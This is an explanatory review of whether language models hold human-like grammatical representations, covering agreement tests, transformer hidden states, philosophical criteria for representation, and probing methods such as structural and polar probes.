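# Do language models use human-like linguistic representations? The kinds of evidence and what each can show

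## Grammatical structure, hidden states and three separate claims

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Most current models do this by predicting each word from the words before it. They learn from a very large amount of writing, without being given a grammar. Linguists explain sentences using structure that isn't visible in the sequence of words, such as which words form a phrase, which noun is the subject of which verb, and where a displaced word belongs. Since the mid-2010s, linguists, computer scientists and philosophers have been asking whether models trained on text develop anything like that structure internally.

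Large language models hardly ever make grammatical mistakes, as the philosopher Raphaël Millière notes in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), but a system that had picked up enough shallow statistical patterns could in principle produce much of the same text. Fluent output therefore doesn't establish whether a model uses human-like linguistic representations, so researchers also examine the numbers the model computes while making its prediction.

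### One sentence and its structure

A present-tense English verb agrees in number with its subject, as in "a key rusts" and "keys rust". In "The keys to the cabinet rust", the verb is plural to agree with "keys", even though the singular "cabinet" comes right before it. This sentence is shortened from an example in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016), and much of this research builds on that study.

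One common way to draw the structure is a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. Only the root depends on no other word. In the example, "rust" is the root, "keys" depends on "rust" as its subject (a link usually labelled nsubj), and "cabinet" depends on "keys". The words "the" and "to" depend on their nouns. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links between them, so "keys" is one step from "rust" and "cabinet" is two. In the string, "cabinet" is closer to "rust" because it comes directly before it, while "keys" is four places away.

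The other common way to draw a sentence's structure groups words into constituents, which are stretches of words that behave as units. In "The keys to the cabinet rust", "the keys to the cabinet" is a constituent because "they" can replace it ("They rust"). It contains the constituent "to the cabinet", which in turn contains "the cabinet". The adjacent words "cabinet rust" are not a constituent in this sentence, though they would be in one about the rust on a cabinet.

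Agreement interests linguists because no fixed window of words is enough to get it right. Linzen and colleagues give a sentence in which ten words separate "building" from its verb "is", and a writer could always add more. Agreement is therefore a standard illustration of the view that words follow "structures, not strings", a slogan that *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) takes from earlier linguistic work.

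A filler-gap dependency is harder to see. In "I know what the lion ate", the word "what" comes at the start of its clause, but people understand it as the object of "ate". Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "ate" the gap. The two can be many words apart, but the gap cannot appear in some positions. For example, "I know what the lion ate and the goat" is ungrammatical, even though its intended meaning is easy to guess.

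### From words to hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe the computation step by step in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it retrieves an embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers) set during training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96), and each layer produces a new vector for every token. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation. Ferrando and colleagues, like others in the field, also call it a "representation", although philosophers set conditions on that word that a list of numbers may not meet.

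A layer has two parts, an attention block and an MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron", also called a feedforward block). Each adds its result to what is already there. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) condenses the update to one line:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

The attention block consists of many attention heads that work in parallel. For each word, a head assigns weights to that word and the ones before it, takes the weighted sum of their transformed hidden states, and adds the result to the current word's hidden state. Only the heads move information from one word to another. The MLP block processes each word separately. It multiplies the word's hidden state by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last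 layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a score for each item in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

Because the blocks only add, a hidden state at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and all the outputs so far. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and carries information from earlier layers to later ones.

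The running example shows what this arrangement demands. The model predicts the verb from the hidden state at "cabinet", the last word before it. That position starts out with the embedding of a singular noun. If the prediction is to depend on "keys", some head or chain of heads has to carry information about "keys" across to "cabinet". Nothing can flow the other way: the hidden state at "keys" is the same whatever words come later. (BERT, an older transformer that many of the early studies examined, is an exception, since its hidden states depend on the words on both sides.)

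Research on hidden states often uses two geometrical terms, direction and subspace. A hidden state with a thousand numbers is a point in a space of a thousand dimensions; Elhage and colleagues put the range at hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A direction is a line through that space, and a hidden state's position along it is a single number. If the states of plural nouns all lay far along some direction and those of singular nouns did not, that direction would carry information about grammatical number. Several directions together span a subspace, which can therefore hold more than one such measurement. Researchers look for directions and subspaces, and rarely for single entries in a hidden state, because single entries of the residual stream have no special status. Rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it,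 would leave the model's output unchanged.

### What a correct verb form shows

Researchers usually test a language model's grammar with minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the property being tested, such as "The keys to the cabinet rust" and "The keys to the cabinet rusts". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Asking the model which sentence is grammatical is a different test, because the result also depends on its ability to answer questions about grammar.

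Researchers compare sentences in pairs because probability reflects more than grammaticality. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) argue that a sentence's probability depends on how likely anyone is to express its message and whether the speaker makes a slip in expressing it. When both sentences in a pair plausibly express the same message, the probability of the message cancels out. Under the paper's error model, the grammatical sentence is then more probable than the ungrammatical one by a factor of about K/ε, where ε is the chance of a slip and K is the number of possible slips. The message probabilities don't cancel when the sentences express different messages. For example, GPT-2, a transformer from 2019, gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people mostly write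 about one moon. We therefore shouldn't expect a single probability cut-off to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, even in a good model.

The first results were poor. Linzen and colleagues tested an LSTM, a pre-transformer type of network that processes a sentence one word at a time, by comparing the probabilities it gave the two verb forms in sentences from Wikipedia. When trained only to predict the next word, it gave the wrong form the higher probability in 6.78% of cases overall. The errors clustered in sentences where an attractor, a noun of the opposite number, came between subject and verb, as "cabinet" does. A far larger LSTM from Google was wrong in 28.5% of sentences with one attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction alone was not enough to learn such dependencies.

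Later results overturned that conclusion. According to Millière's review, BERT performed almost perfectly on the same task in 2019, with no visible decline as the number of attractors grew. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) widened the testing to 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs, covering twelve grammatical phenomena. GPT-2 scored 89.0% on subject-verb agreement, against 90.9% for individual human judges. The gap was wider on the whole benchmark, at 81.5% against 88.6%. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) extended agreement pairs to many languages, and *BLiMPPI* (2026) reports that the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 97.7% on the Dutch pairs and 99.3% on the Greek. Some weak spots remain (EuroLLM, a 9-billion-parameter model, scores 67.8% in Icelandic), but there is no longer much doubt that models can identify the correct verb form in widely written languages.

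It is hard to tell how the model chooses the verb form, because several rules give the same answer most of the time. *Collocational bootstrapping* (2026) distinguishes three: the verb agrees with the most recent noun, with the first noun, or with the subject. Only the subject rule requires anything like a syntactic tree.

| Beginning of the sentence | Nearest noun | First noun | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
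| The keys … | rust | rust | rust |
| The keys to the cabinets … | rust | rust | rust |
| The keys to the cabinet … | rusts | rust | rust |
| Near the door the keys to the cabinet … | rusts | rusts | rust |

The running example rules out the nearest-noun rule but not the first-noun rule. In ordinary text, predicting the verb's number rarely requires grammatical structure. Linzen and colleagues trained a network to predict it from only the nouns in a sentence, in order. The network's error rate was about 5% overall, but between 40% and 46% in sentences with attractors.

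In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested what models learn when the training text never separates the rules. They removed from English Wikipedia text the sentences in which other nouns come between subject and verb, along with deeply nested ones, and trained small GPT-2-type models from scratch on the rest. On test pairs with attractors, these models were right 56% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Models whose first phase of training included the removed kinds of sentence reached 61%. Both figures are low, and they give little sign of a strong built-in bias towards the tree-based rule, at least in models this small.

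A model can also choose the correct verb form for reasons unrelated to the nouns. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, followed small models through training and found that they first give higher probability to whichever verb form is more common. For most verbs that is the plural, because it is also the bare form. A model at that stage would very likely pass on "The keys to the cabinet rust" and fail on "The key to the cabinets rusts", so a fair test has to include both. The models next become sensitive to the word just before the verb, and their accuracy falls on some of the sentences with attractors. They improve on all the sentence types only later.

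Test designs have tightened in response. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) uses pairs with zero to three attractors, 700 for each number of attractors, and then repeats them with the invented nouns "wug" and "wugs" as subjects, so that remembering which verbs usually accompany which nouns doesn't help. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the template-made pairs in BLiMP for low structural diversity and implausible meanings. The less the sentences vary, the more likely it is that some shortcut fits them all. Better pairs eliminate more rival rules, but only those the designers thought of, and even a high score does not show which internal state produced it.

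### Encoding, use and likeness to people

"The model represents syntax" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that the hidden states encode a structure, meaning that someone with access to them could recover it. In the running example, this might mean that the hidden state at "cabinet" reveals that the subject is plural. The standard way to test this is with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a grammatical property from hidden states while the model stays unchanged. A probe that finds a plural in the state at "keys" is unsurprising, because word vectors carry number from the start. In the network that Linzen and colleagues trained to predict verb number, the main axis of variation among the word vectors separated singular from plural nouns almost perfectly. Finding the number of "keys" in the state at "cabinet"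 would be more informative, provided it is there because "keys" is the subject.

The claim that a model uses the encoded information is stronger. It requires that the model's output depend on that information in the way its content would predict. A transformer can easily encode information without using it because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, whatever a layer adds to the residual stream persists unless a later layer actively deletes it. A probe could therefore read the number of "keys" from the hidden state even if every later layer ignored it. To test for use, researchers intervene on the hidden state. They might replace the part that seems to carry number with its value from "The key to the cabinet" and see whether the probability moves from "rust" to "rusts". The change should also be specific. If "shine" overtook "rust", or the output turned to nonsense, the intervention would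 have disturbed the model without showing that it had changed the encoding of grammatical number.

A representation can pass both tests and still not be human-like. For example, a model might store the number of the first noun in each sentence and inflect verbs to match. The model encodes and uses this information, and its output is mostly correct, but the first noun is not always the subject. Calling a representation human-like adds the claim that it resembles what people have. That claim needs to specify the kind of resemblance, because "human" can refer to several things: the categories that linguists posit, such as subject and constituent (though linguists disagree over which grammar is right), the steps by which people process a sentence as they hear or read it, or activity in the brain.

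Even in people, behavior doesn't always match the grammar a linguist would write down. Speakers sometimes produce agreement errors like "The key to the cabinets rust", and they do so much more often with a plural attractor than with a singular one. This asymmetry comes from processing and isn't part of the linguist's grammar. A model that never made such errors would therefore match the linguist's rule but behave differently from people, who on most accounts have that rule in their heads. The LSTM that Linzen and colleagues trained to predict verb number did make these errors, slightly more often with plural attractors, but the asymmetry was much weaker than in people.

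Futrell (2026), in *What can language models tell us about language?*, therefore treats models as systems for comparison, which share some properties with human speakers and lack others. Hidden states might also predict recordings from a reader's brain merely because both vary with how common or expected each word is. This kind of match could occur even if nothing in the model corresponded to a grammatical subject.

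## What a state must do to count as a representation

Machine-learning researchers call almost any vector between a network's input and its output a representation. By that definition, language models trivially represent syntax. Philosophers of cognitive science usually use the word more narrowly, for an internal stand-in that a system relies on when dealing with the thing it stands for. Several have recently worked out what a hidden state would have to do to meet this definition.

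*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways scientists and philosophers use the word "representation" into three levels. The first level includes any state that carries information about something. The second also requires the information to be useful, or in a format the system could use. The third requires that the system actually use it.

The first level is too broad for this question. A person's heart rate carries information about how excited they are, so it would count as representing excitement. The first level also doesn't distinguish correct representations from mistaken ones. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the visual field may reach left for an object on their right. We would naturally say that their visual system misrepresents the object's position, but as Baker and colleagues point out, that system carries as much information about the scene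 as anyone else's. Carrying information also doesn't determine what a state is about, since a hidden state that correlates with a plural subject will usually correlate with a plural first noun too.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) gives the example of a bimetallic strip, which bends as the temperature changes. Calling the strip a representation adds little unless some system uses it as a stand-in for temperature. The philosopher William Ramsey called this the "job description challenge": describing a state as a representation should explain something that describing it as a "reliable causal relay" doesn't.

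### Harding's three criteria

The most detailed tests for language models are in Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). She picks one component of a model and divides the model around it. The encoder is everything that computes the component's hidden state from the sentence, and the decoder is everything that computes the output from that state. For "The keys to the cabinet rust", the component might be the hidden state at "cabinet" in a middle layer, and the task might be to predict the next word. The component represents a property, such as the number of the subject, if it meets three criteria:

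- **Information:** across many sentences, its states carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for the state to get the property wrong.

Harding tests for information with a probe. The quantity of interest is the mutual information between the property Z and the hidden state h:

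I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before looking at the state, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains after. Suppose half of all subjects are plural, so H(Z) is 1 bit. If a probe's average prediction loss is 0.2 bits, the remaining uncertainty is at most 0.2 bits, and the states carry at least 0.8 bits about number. They may carry more, because a probe can fail to find information that is there.

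Use is harder to test because nobody knows how the decoder reads the information, even though researchers can inspect every multiplication it performs. Harding therefore substitutes probes for the decoder, considering all the successful ones that are plausible models of how it might read the property. An "ablate" intervention changes the hidden state so that all of these probes become less certain about the property. For example, a probe that gave "plural" a probability of 95% might now give it 60%. Probes for other properties should still predict roughly what they did before. If the model's output gets worse, the model was using the information.

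The requirement to leave other properties unchanged matters because one hidden state encodes many of them. Harding imagines BERT filling in the missing verb in "The man with the children … at us", where it should prefer "waves" to "wave". Suppose researchers remove the information about number and the preference disappears. BERT may have relied on number, but if the removal also scrambled the encoding of which words depend on which, BERT may have relied on that information instead.

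To test for misrepresentation, Harding uses a "correct" intervention, which moves the probes' predictions towards the true answer and again leaves other properties unchanged. Her example is a hypothesis about why BERT might classify "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. "Waltzes" is a noun here but can also be a verb, as in "she waltzes". If BERT represented it as a verb, the sentence would have two main verbs with nothing to connect them, which would explain the classification. The cause might also be something else, such as the sentence's unusual wording.

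Harding describes a test of this hypothesis but doesn't run it. Researchers would change a hidden state so that the probes give "noun" a higher probability for "waltzes", without changing what they predict for "danced" or other relevant properties. They would then measure again the probability BERT gives to the sentence being grammatical. If it rises, the original state had misrepresented "waltzes". If it doesn't, the explanation fails for that component, and researchers can try another one.

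Because no experiment can train every plausible probe or check every other property, Harding suggests training several probes per property and checking the properties that appear in plausible rival explanations. Whether a state counts as a representation then becomes a matter of degree. If no intervention can change one property without changing another, she accepts that there may be no fact about which of them the state represents. This might be true of the grammatical number of the subject and that of the first noun in a model that never learned to treat them differently.

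### Yetman's four conditions

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) gives four conditions and says that any state meeting all of them is a representation. He leaves open whether every representation has to meet them. He illustrates the conditions with a map of Toronto.

A city map carries information about the city's streets (information). Its owner can use that information to steer (exploitability). Steering by the map lets them navigate robustly, meaning they still find their way when circumstances change slightly (behaviour). The map is a causal part of the mechanism that produces this navigation (role). It also carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the inks, because its owner does nothing that depends on that information.

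Yetman argues that behaviour alone can't show that these conditions hold. A driver who reaches a school by an unfamiliar route may have a map, or may turn right at every corner in a town where that happens to work. Researchers therefore have to look inside the model.

His clearest case is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model still made legal moves 99.98% of the time when a quarter of the game tree was missing from its training data, so it can't have been looking up memorised games. Nanda and colleagues then found that a simple probe could read the board position from the model's hidden states. When they changed those states so that a piece switched sides, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

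### Can a representation be unable to err?

Yetman drops the misrepresentation criterion. He thinks it rests on the idea that correct representations explain success and incorrect ones explain failure, and he uses maps to argue against that idea. A driver who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways will do fine with a map that is wrong about everything else.

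These examples are more damaging to Harding's test than to her criterion. The criterion requires only that a state could be wrong, and the highway map is wrong about most of the city. But the examples do show that correcting a state needn't improve the output. If a model's later layers systematically misused information about grammatical number, correcting that information could make the model's verb forms worse. The test can also detect misrepresentation where there is none. If a state gave "noun" a probability of 90% and raising this to 99% slightly improved BERT's output, the state would count as having misrepresented the word, although it only encoded some uncertainty.

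Yetman also objects that knowledge is a kind of representation and that nobody can know something false. But a belief that counts as knowledge could usually have been false, and then it wouldn't have been knowledge.

One reason to keep the criterion that a representation can be wrong is what philosophers, following Jerry Fodor, call the disjunction problem, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) treats as a test for any serious theory of representation. Suppose a hidden state usually signals a plural subject but sometimes responds to a plural attractor, as in "The key to the cabinets". We could say that it represents plural subjects and is sometimes wrong, or that it represents "a plural subject or a plural noun nearby" and is always right. Unless states can be wrong, we can always redescribe a mistake in the second way.

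The two accounts also differ on some actual states. A model's embedding for "keys" carries information about which token was in the input, and later layers use it, so it seems to meet all four of Yetman's conditions. But unless the hardware fails, the embedding can't misrepresent the token, so on Harding's account it doesn't represent the token at all. That seems right, because the embedding works much like the bimetallic strip.

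### Does a representation belong to a task?

Harding defines representation relative to a task. For example, a component might represent number for the task of predicting the next word. Yetman thinks this makes the claim too narrow. Having a map of Toronto should help explain how someone gets from any point in the city to any other, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Likewise, a representation of number should help explain more than one kind of behaviour.

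However, Yetman's own account also depends on the task, since he concedes that robustness varies with the task and the environment. BERT, for example, sometimes labels one sentence as following from another because they share words. This shortcut is robust on many standard datasets but fails on datasets designed to expose it, so whether the behaviour condition holds depends partly on which datasets researchers use. Yetman also allows that a state may play a representational role in one context and not in another, just as a sculpture represents something in a gallery but not when used as a paperweight. Harding puts the task into the definition, whereas Yetman brings it in when deciding what counts as robust.

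An experiment on verb agreement by itself supports only a claim about verb agreement. To claim that a model has a general representation of number, researchers would also have to show that the same states affect other choices that depend on number, such as whether the model continues with "they" or "it".

### Shea's account and structural correspondence

Both accounts draw heavily on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). Shea counts an outcome as a success if the system produces it robustly and some process has stabilised the behaviour because it led to that outcome. The process might be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the behaviour's contribution to keeping the system going. A frog snaps at small black moving things, but the behaviour persisted because those things were usually flies, so catching a pellet is a failure. On Shea's account,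 an internal state represents whatever it must carry information about, or correspond to, in order to explain the system's success.

The philosopher Frances Egan objects that on this account representational content adds nothing to the explanation. Shea has answered this and other criticisms in a reply to reviewers. The worry seems especially pressing for language models, since researchers can list every calculation a model performs. The usual answer is that content lets one explanation cover many cases. "The state encodes a plural subject" can explain the verb form after "keys", "dogs" or "wugs", whatever words come in between, while the list of calculations would be different in each case.

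In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) applies Shea's idea of success to training. A model trained only to predict the next token succeeds when it predicts a likely continuation, which isn't always a grammatical one. If writers often produced "The key to the cabinets are missing", then "are" would be a successful prediction. Whether an intervention improves the output therefore depends on the task, which is a reason to follow Harding and state the task explicitly.

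Williams mainly discusses the structural-correspondence view, a rival to accounts based on information. On this view, a set of internal states represents a set of things because relations among the states mirror relations among the things, as distances on a map mirror distances in a city. The view suits syntax well. If the distances between words' hidden states matched the words' distances in the dependency tree across many sentences, the hidden states would correspond to the structure of the tree.

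Correspondences are easy to find, though, so Williams adds two requirements. First, later processing must be sensitive to the internal relations. Slight differences in colour between someone's neurons might happen to match something outside the brain, but no process in the brain responds to their colour. Second, the system's success must depend on how good the correspondence is. Distances in a frog's neural activity might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies.

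A correspondence may also be a by-product of patterns in text. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found that the more alike two colours are, the more similar the hidden states that BERT and related models produce for their names. Williams points out that the models may be using patterns in how people use colour words, which mirror the relations between colours. The same could be true of syntax, since words that are close together in a syntax tree also tend to occur together in text.

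The structural view may be compatible with Harding's, and Shea accepts both kinds of relation. But testing the structural view requires different experiments, because changing one hidden state and watching the output shows that the state matters, not that the model is sensitive to distances between states.

Millière concludes that experiments which intervene on hidden states provide "preliminary evidence" that language models represent syntactic features. He matches Harding's criteria to three kinds of result: successful probes, worse performance after researchers reduce the syntactic information, and better performance after they correct it. In a 2018 example of the last kind, Giulianelli and colleagues improved an LSTM's verb agreement by adjusting its encoding of number. "Preliminary" seems fair, because such corrections generally relied on a single probe, while Harding's definition calls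 for a range of probes.

### Five ways of being human-like

A hidden state that passes all these tests for the subject's grammatical number represents that number, but none of the tests involves people. The table lists five ways such a representation could be human-like. This classification is the reference's own, and a model could match people in some of these ways but not others.

| Respect | What has to match | Evidence that bears on it |
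|---|---|---|
| Category | The state groups words as people do, for example treating subjects as a class | Probes and interventions on sentences that separate the category from its rivals |
| Generalisation | The state applies to new words and constructions where people's knowledge does | Out-of-distribution tests of outputs, probes and interventions |
| Errors | The model goes wrong on the same sentences, in the same way | Human errors and judgments on the same sentences |
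| Similarity structure | Sentences or words that are alike for people are alike in the model | Human similarity judgments and brain recordings, compared with hidden states |
| Processing steps | The model reaches its answer through the same intermediate results | Interventions that test a step-by-step algorithm, with human data on timing |

Harding's tests come closest to addressing the category because they concern which property a state represents. The answer depends on which alternative properties the researchers consider. In "There are keys on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", but many linguists analyse "there" as the subject. Without sentences like this, it would be hard to tell a state that encodes "the noun the verb agrees with" from one that encodes "the subject".

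Generalisation goes beyond Yetman's robustness, which requires only that behaviour persist through small changes. A human-like representation should generalise as far as people's knowledge does, and no further.

To compare errors fairly, researchers have to test people and models under similar conditions. Millière describes a case where they did not do this at first. Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that GPT-2-XL did worse than chance on sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are…", and concluded that transformers lack an important part of human grammatical ability. But the people had received training and feedback, while the model had received no examples. When Lampinen gave a larger model, Chinchilla, a few examples in 2023, it did better than people even on the hardest sentences. His reanalysis suggested that people, too, were close to guessing the first few times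 they met difficult structures.

Researchers often compare two systems using representational similarity analysis. They measure how similar each pair of sentences is within each system, then check whether the two sets of similarities agree. They don't need to know which part of one system corresponds to which part of the other. Chrupała and Alishahi used the method in 2019 to show that similarities among several models' hidden states partly match similarities among syntax trees. Syntax trees are linguists' descriptions of sentences, so showing a likeness to people would require human data. Since the method is correlational, a match doesn't show that either system uses the structure.

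Shared processing steps are probably the hardest to establish. Millière discusses an argument by the philosopher Gabe Dupre that even if researchers worked out exactly how a model solves a grammatical task, they couldn't infer that people solve it the same way. An algorithm recovered from a model is therefore only a hypothesis about how people solve the task. To test it, researchers need evidence of what people compute and when, such as where readers slow down in a sentence.

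## Reading grammar out of hidden states with probes

To test whether hidden states encode a grammatical property, researchers usually train a probe. They take sentences that people have annotated, for example with each word's part of speech, run them through the model, and save the hidden states from one layer. They then train the probe to predict the annotations from those states and measure its accuracy on new sentences.

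The simplest probe is linear. It computes a score for each label from the hidden state h,

scores = Wh + b

and predicts the label with the highest score. Training sets the matrix W and the constants b. To tell singular from plural, a linear probe in effect measures how far the state lies along one direction. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) probe adds one or two non-linear steps, so it can pick up patterns that no single direction captures.

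A probe's accuracy means little by itself, because most English words nearly always have the same part of speech and a probe that recognises the word can usually guess the label. Researchers therefore run the same probe on a baseline, such as the word embeddings from before the first layer or the hidden states of an untrained network. Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021), in *Does My Representation Capture X?*, also advise training probes of many sizes, since a difference between two layers or two models is more convincing if it holds at every size.

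### A tree as a set of distances

A part-of-speech probe classifies one word at a time, but a dependency tree connects all the words of a sentence. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested whether the distances between words' hidden states match the number of steps between those words in the tree. These step counts determine the whole tree, because the pairs one step apart are its links.

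Hidden states hold much besides syntax, so the raw distances needn't match. The structural probe therefore multiplies each state by a matrix B, which can stretch some directions and discard others. The squared distance between words i and j is then

d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j))

In other words, the probe subtracts one hidden state from the other, multiplies the difference by B, squares each number in the result and adds up the squares. The same B has to work for every pair of words in every sentence. Training looks for the B that minimises

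Σ_s (1/|s|²) Σ_{i,j} | d_T(w_i, w_j) − d_B(h_i, h_j)² |

where d_T is the number of steps in the annotated tree and |s| is the number of words in sentence s. Dividing by |s|² keeps long sentences, which have more pairs, from dominating.

In "The keys to the cabinet rust", the target is 1 for "keys" and "rust", 1 for "keys" and "cabinet", and 2 for "cabinet" and "rust". Suppose B maps "keys" to the point (0, 0), "rust" to (1, 0) and "cabinet" to (0, 1). The squared distances are then 1, 1 and 1² + 1² = 2, which match the targets exactly.

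Ordinary distances couldn't fit this tree. The words "The", "cabinet" and "rust" are each one step from "keys" and two steps from one another. With ordinary distances, "keys" would have to lie halfway between "The" and "cabinet", and also halfway between "The" and "rust", which would put "cabinet" and "rust" in the same place. With squared distances, each link can have its own perpendicular direction. This is probably part of why Hewitt and Manning found that squaring worked better in practice, though they did not settle why.

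To turn the predicted distances back into a tree, researchers link the closest pair of words, then the next closest, skipping any link that would close a loop, until all the words are connected. The main score is the percentage of links in the annotated tree that the probe recovers, ignoring their direction and type. Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe so that the squared length of Bh matches a word's depth, the number of steps from the root. The deeper of two linked words depends on the other.

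They tested BERT and ELMo, an LSTM-based model from 2018, on newspaper sentences:

| Input to the probe | Links correct | Correlation with tree distances | Root found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model: each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word embeddings | 26.8% | 0.44 | 54.3% |
| Average of the sentence's embeddings, weighted by nearness | 51.7% | 0.61 | 54.3% |
| Untrained LSTM layer on top of the embeddings | 59.8% | 0.73 | 64.4% |
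| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 | 89.4% |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 | 90.1% |

Linking each word to the next gets almost half the links right, because so many English dependencies join neighbouring words. In the running example, it would get two of the five, "The keys" and "the cabinet". The untrained layer is the most informative baseline, because it mixes context into each word's vector, as ELMo's first layer does, but has not been trained on text. BERT-large at its best layer beats this baseline by almost 23 points.

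The probe also needs only a small part of the space. BERT-large's hidden states have 1,024 dimensions, but letting B map to more than 64 or 128 brought no further gain. This is the kind of structural correspondence that Williams discusses, but the experiment doesn't test whether BERT's later layers respond to the distances.

### Direction and type

The structural probe's target distances are the same for "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat." The depth probe also indicates that both nouns depend on the verb, but not which one is the subject. In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) proposed that the direction of the difference between two hidden states encodes this information.

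Their polar probe learns one matrix B. As before, squared distances should match the tree. The vectors B(h_i − h_j) should also point the same way for links of the same type and be at right angles for links of different types. Training penalises the squared gap between the cosine of each pair of vectors and its target, which is 1 for the same type and 0 for different types. In the running example, the vector from "rust" to "keys" should point the same way as the vector from "bark" to "dogs" in "The dogs bark", since both links are nsubj. Swapping the two words in the subtraction reverses the vector, so its direction shows which word depends on which.

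Diego-Simón and colleagues tested the probe by checking whether links of the same type pointed in more similar directions than links of different types. The polar probe scored 95% and the structural probe 74%, where chance is 50%. The raw hidden states scored 80% without a probe, probably because nouns, verbs and other parts of speech occupy different regions of the space. A polar probe trained on a model with random weights scored 50%, so the probe can't sort the links without a trained model's hidden states.

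The strictest score counts a link only if its position, direction and type are all correct. BERT-large scored 70.2, compared with 62.9 for Llama 2 and 60.6 for Mistral, two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. BERT probably benefits from using the words on both sides of each word. Llama 2 and Mistral use only the preceding words, so when two words are linked, only the later word's state can change to bring the two states closer together.

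Most links in natural text are short, so average scores on it can hide systematic errors. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested both probes on 80,000 generated sentences with controlled structure. On sentences with one prepositional phrase between subject and verb, such as "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe produced more wrong trees than right ones. It tended to link the verb to both nouns. The paper gives "The keys to the cabinet are big" as an example of this error, so the probe would probably also link "cabinet" directly to "rust" in the running example.

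Distance lowered accuracy even without an extra noun. In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", where only adverbs separate the subject from the verb, a distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Accuracy also fell with depth in the tree. For links ten levels down in natural sentences, the probes did about as badly as the raw hidden states.

The polar probe made more mistakes when a second noun had the same number as the subject, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", than when it had a different number, as in "The mouse by the cats moves". People choosing a verb form, by contrast, make more mistakes when the numbers differ.

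Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the errors may arise because the probe's training sentences contain mostly links between neighbouring words, because the model encodes trees in a non-linear form, or because it doesn't encode some of the structure. Their results don't show which explanation is right. An informal test in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's blog post about the original probe, looked more favourable. In four sentences with a growing number of nouns between subject and verb, the subject and verb stayed close in BERT-large's states, though some other links were wrong. The 2025 study also found the problem somewhat milder in BERT, which suggests that it depends at least partly on the model.

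### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it might learn to assign the labels by itself and use the hidden states only to identify the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. For part-of-speech tagging, they made a control task that randomly assigns one of the 45 tags to each word in the vocabulary. "Keys" might get tag 12 and "cabinet" tag 31 in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these labels from text, so a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

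For dependencies, the control task sends each word to an arbitrary place instead. Every occurrence of a given word attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity. On ELMo's first layer they found:

| Probe | Task | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
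|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Part of speech | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP | Part of speech | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Bilinear | Dependency links | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP | Dependency links | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The linear and MLP probes predict parts of speech about equally well, but the MLP learns random tags almost as easily as real ones. On dependencies, the MLP does slightly better with arbitrary links than with real ones. Its high scores on the real tasks are therefore weak evidence about what ELMo represents.

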